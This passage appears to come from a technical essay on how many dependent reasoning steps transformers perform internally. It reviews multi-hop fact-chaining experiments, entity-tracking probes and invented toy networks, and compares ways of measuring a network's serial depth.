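Doubling is harder when the links are facts stored in the weights. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using 500 invented people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as instructor or adviser, which lead to random people in the next group. The questions start in the first group and chain two, three or four relations, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 small architecture on all the facts and a sample of the questions, then tested it on unseen questions.

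| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set tested that reached 80% accuracy | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The training set had to grow tenfold with each additional hop. On four hops, accuracy was 6.3% after training on a million questions and 100% after two million. The network had 12 layers in both cases, so a lack of depth did not cause the failure. When training started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed far more data for longer chains.

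Yao and colleagues found that the amount of data needed depended on the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough, although the network still had to chain four facts.

In a preliminary experiment with 250 people and 10 relations, they varied the number of layers. The table shows accuracy in percent:

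| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Accuracy passed 90% at three layers for two hops, four layers for three hops and five layers for four hops. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the required depth grows linearly, but two to four hops is too short a range to rule out slower growth. The logarithmic formula for links in a prompt gives three, three and four layers, all within one layer of the measured depths.

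They also prove a linear lower bound. In the question, the relations come before the person's name, so the vectors at those tokens can't depend on the name. The last four tokens, starting with the name, have to collect everything they need to know about the chain of relations through attention. With *L* layers, *H* heads, a width of *d* and *p* bits per number, they can collect at most $4LpdH$ bits. For a suitable set of relations, the number of different chains grows exponentially with *k*, and distinguishing them takes more than $k/2$ bits. This gives

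$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the name. With GPT-2 small's 12 heads and width of 768, and 32 bits per number, the bound's denominator is about 2.4 million. The theorem also requires *k* to be at most the number of people minus two, or 498 here, so the bound never exceeds one layer in this experiment. It describes how depth must grow asymptotically, but it can't explain why four hops took five layers.

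The task alone doesn't show that the network performed four lookups either. The network could learn each pair of relations as a single relation, which would reduce four dependent lookups to two. It would then have to learn 40,000 entries for the first two relations and another 40,000 for the last two, instead of 8,000 single facts, which is a lot for a small network.

Probes and interventions on the four-hop model give better evidence. Linear probes could consistently recover the people at all four hops only at the last token. Yao and colleagues then replaced the residual stream at that token, one layer at a time, with the stream from another question that had a different person at one hop and the same people at the others. Changing the person at the first hop lowered the probability of the correct answer most at layer 1 and had little effect in higher layers. For the second hop, the effect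 was mainly at layers 2 and 3, and for later hops it was in deeper layers. Patches at the relation tokens fit this order. Patching the token for the fourth relation still had an effect at layer 4, which suggests that the network reads that token only then.

A chain of lookups would produce this order. If the network had stored pairs of relations instead, the answer would not depend on the person at the first hop. However, the measure shows only that the right answer became less likely, not that the model then followed the relations from the inserted person. Still, the network clearly spread its hops over successive layers, a pattern that Csordás and colleagues' depth score did not detect in Llama on MQuAKE.

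### Hop counts for pretrained models

Large pretrained models are harder to test because they have learned many associations between real entities. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments that address this by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Success requires two dependent lookups if the new fact is the only thing connecting the invented person to the final answer.

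The failure with two invented facts can't be due to a shortage of layers, since the same kind of question works when one fact is real. A more likely cause is the one Zhang and colleagues found in their small transformer, where the layers that performed the second hop had never learned facts that appeared only on their own. A real fact has probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as the second step of a chain.

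Pretrained models can fail even when the prompt states the facts and they don't need to remember them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens and gave them a simple two-hop question. Three sentences state people's birth years, three more state that other people were born in the same year as one of them, and the model must connect the two to answer. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. No model reliably did better, although the 8B transformers reached about 50% when there was no other text. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

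A score of 50% could mean that a model solves a quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest, since $\frac14 + \frac34 \times \frac13 = \frac12$. It could also mean that the model always rules out one of the three years and guesses between the other two. Ruling out one year might require no chain at all, so a score of 50% doesn't establish a lower bound of two steps.

The 8B transformers have 32 layers, while the construction by Sanford and colleagues follows two links in three layers. Allen-Zhu argues that what a mechanism can express matters less than what training teaches, and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. The 8B transformers were base models without further training, so the result doesn't carry over to the assistants that companies release.

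Longer texts can also lower scores without adding any hops. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports F1 scores (overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) for questions about a supplied text. Direct answers scored 0.90 on one-hop questions, 0.29 on two-hop and 0.17 on three-hop, compared with 0.96, 0.81 and 0.63 with written reasoning. On two-hop questions, the direct score fell from 0.57 with a 500-token text to 0.10 with an 8,000-token text. The number of hops and layers is the same at both lengths, so at least part of this decline comes from the difficulty of finding the relevant facts.

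Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly with filler in the prompt. This is one of the higher published results for real facts, and newer models may well do better. It implies three dependent lookups only if shortcuts and stored combinations would give much less than 34%. Opus 4's 7% on the same kind of question is much weaker evidence, because a few questions with easily guessed answers could produce it.

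### Boxes whose contents change

Some tasks seem to require serial computation but don't. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the objects in seven boxes, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", then asked for the contents of one box. A person would probably update a mental list after each operation, which takes one dependent step per operation.

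Tang and colleagues looked for such a list in CodeLlama-13B, mainly with linear probes at the last token. For objects the text mentioned, probes for which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% (chance is about 50%). The model therefore seems to work out the contents of only the box in question.

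It could still apply the operations to that box one after another, layer by layer, in which case the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Instead, the probes for earlier contents peaked at about the same layers as those for the final contents, and were less accurate. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant information from all the operations in parallel. The probes alone would not establish this, because a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

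Their study of removal supports the conclusion. They found that the model marks a removed object with a tag at the object's own token, and that the tag later makes the object a less likely answer for every box. When they erased the tag in early layers, the model named the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box number had no such effect. A tag without a box predicts particular mistakes, which they tested on 300 prompts of each type. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated an object as gone:

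| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes an object from one of two boxes that contain one | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 66%, 73% and 24% of these mistakes in CodeLlama. The 24% rate, for returned objects, makes sense because the model also has to determine which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made that mistake, so it must somehow take the order of operations into account.

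The task has low depth, although Tang and colleagues call it fundamentally sequential. Each operation names the object it affects, so the last operation that mentions an object determines where it is. A network can find that operation for all objects in parallel, however long the list is. Operations such as "move everything in Box 2 to Box 5" would make the task a better test of serial depth, because their result would depend on what was in Box 2 at that moment.

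Processing operations in parallel can still take several dependent steps. Using path patching, Tang and colleagues found four groups of attention heads that retrieve an object after a put operation. The first group connects the object's position with the box number, the second passes the position to the box number in the question, the third passes it to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name. This chain is four attention steps long, but it doesn't have to get longer when the text contains more operations.

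### Four invented networks

We can compare the measures directly on networks whose steps we define ourselves. The four invented networks below each have 12 layers and answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To exclude attention, we assume each has a single token position, whose vector contains both "Dallas" and "capital" from the start.

- **Chain:** The MLP in layer 3 reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas". The MLP in layer 9 reads "Texas" and "capital" and writes "Austin".
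- **Unused bridge:** Layer 3 writes "Texas" in the same way, but layer 9 ignores it and gets "Austin" straight from "Dallas" and "capital".
- **Votes:** Layers 2 to 5 each read "Dallas" and add 3 to the score of "Texas" and 2 to the scores of "Austin" and "Houston". Layers 6 to 9 each read "capital" and add 3 to every state capital.
- **Spread lookup:** Layer 5 reads "Dallas" and "capital" and writes a code that resembles no name, layer 6 turns it into another such code, and layer 7 turns that into "Austin". Together, the three layers do the work of one stored association.

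Four measurements are then possible. The logit lens shows the first layer at which "Texas" and "Austin" each rank first. A swap after layer 5 exchanges only the directions for "Texas" and "California". The minimum sufficient path length is found by replacing all longer paths with those from the question about Oakland. The logit-lens score is the first layer at which the lens's top token matches the final answer, which is a one-token version of Hu and colleagues' overlap cut-off.

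| Network | Longest chain of sublayers | "Texas" / "Austin" first at layer | Answer after the swap | Minimum sufficient path | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 3 / 9 | Sacramento | 2 | 9 |
| Unused bridge | 1 | 3 / 9 | Austin | 1 | 9 |
| Votes | 1 | 2 / 7 | Austin | 1 | 7 |
| Spread lookup | 3 | never / 7 | Austin | 3 | 7 |

The lens shows "Texas" before "Austin" in three networks, but only the chain depends on that order. In the network with the unused bridge, "Texas" is present but no later step uses it. In the voting network, "Texas" leads 12 points to 11 after layer 6, and "Austin" leads 14 to 12 after layer 7, because the votes for capitals come later. If the layers voted in the opposite order, "Austin" would appear first and the answer would be the same. Liu and colleagues found that the order can also reverse in real models, on four-hop questions in Llama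 3.

The lens detects no intermediate result in the spread lookup, although this network has the longest chain. The codes in layers 5 and 6 don't correspond to any word.

The swap correctly identifies the one network that relies on "Texas", but it can't distinguish the voting network, which has a chain of one sublayer, from the spread lookup, which has a chain of three. A swap can only test a value that the researcher has thought of.

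Path length gives the correct number of sublayers in every case, but that number is not a count of hops. The spread lookup has a path length of 3 for a single association, and the chain has a path length of 2 for two lookups. Comparing the chain with the one-hop question about the state shows that the second hop adds one sublayer.

The logit-lens score measures how late the network writes the answer. If we moved the lookup in the network with the unused bridge from layer 9 to layer 4, the score would drop from 9 to 4, but the network's dependent chain would still be one sublayer long. The score for the network with two chained lookups would also change if we moved them to layers 1 and 2.

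### Networks compiled from programs

To see how noisy the measures are in practice, which invented networks can't show, researchers could use *Tracr* (2023), which compiles programs into working transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. The compiled network carries out the program as written, so its intermediate values and their dependencies are known.

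To calibrate depth measures, researchers could compile programs with one to eight dependent steps into transformers, adding unused layers so that all the networks have the same depth. They could also include programs that compute a value and never use it, and programs that do the same number of operations in parallel branches. A good measure would increase with the number of dependent steps and would not be affected by unused layers, unused values or parallel operations.

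Nobody appears to have published such a calibration for depth measures, but researchers have used compiled networks to test methods that search for the circuit behind a behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares three automatic methods on two networks compiled with Tracr. All three recovered the known circuit perfectly, but only when the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it. An ablation switches off a connection, for example by setting its signal to zero or by replacing it with the signal from another input. Some connections matter under one kind of ablation but not another.

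The same compiled network can have two different path lengths if a connection in the middle of its longest chain counts under one ablation but not under another. A calibration would therefore have to choose the ablation first, even though the program is known.

*InterpBench* (2024) shows how much the weights of compiled networks differ from those of trained ones, and warns against tuning methods on such unrealistic networks. Tracr also gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so a logit lens would reveal little apart from the output variable. A measure that works on a compiled network might still fail on a language model, where many features share directions.

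*InterpBench* provides networks trained to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary transformers. Yao and colleagues' models would also be useful test cases because they were trained in the ordinary way, the intermediate answers are known for every question, and interventions have already shown in which layers the hops take place.
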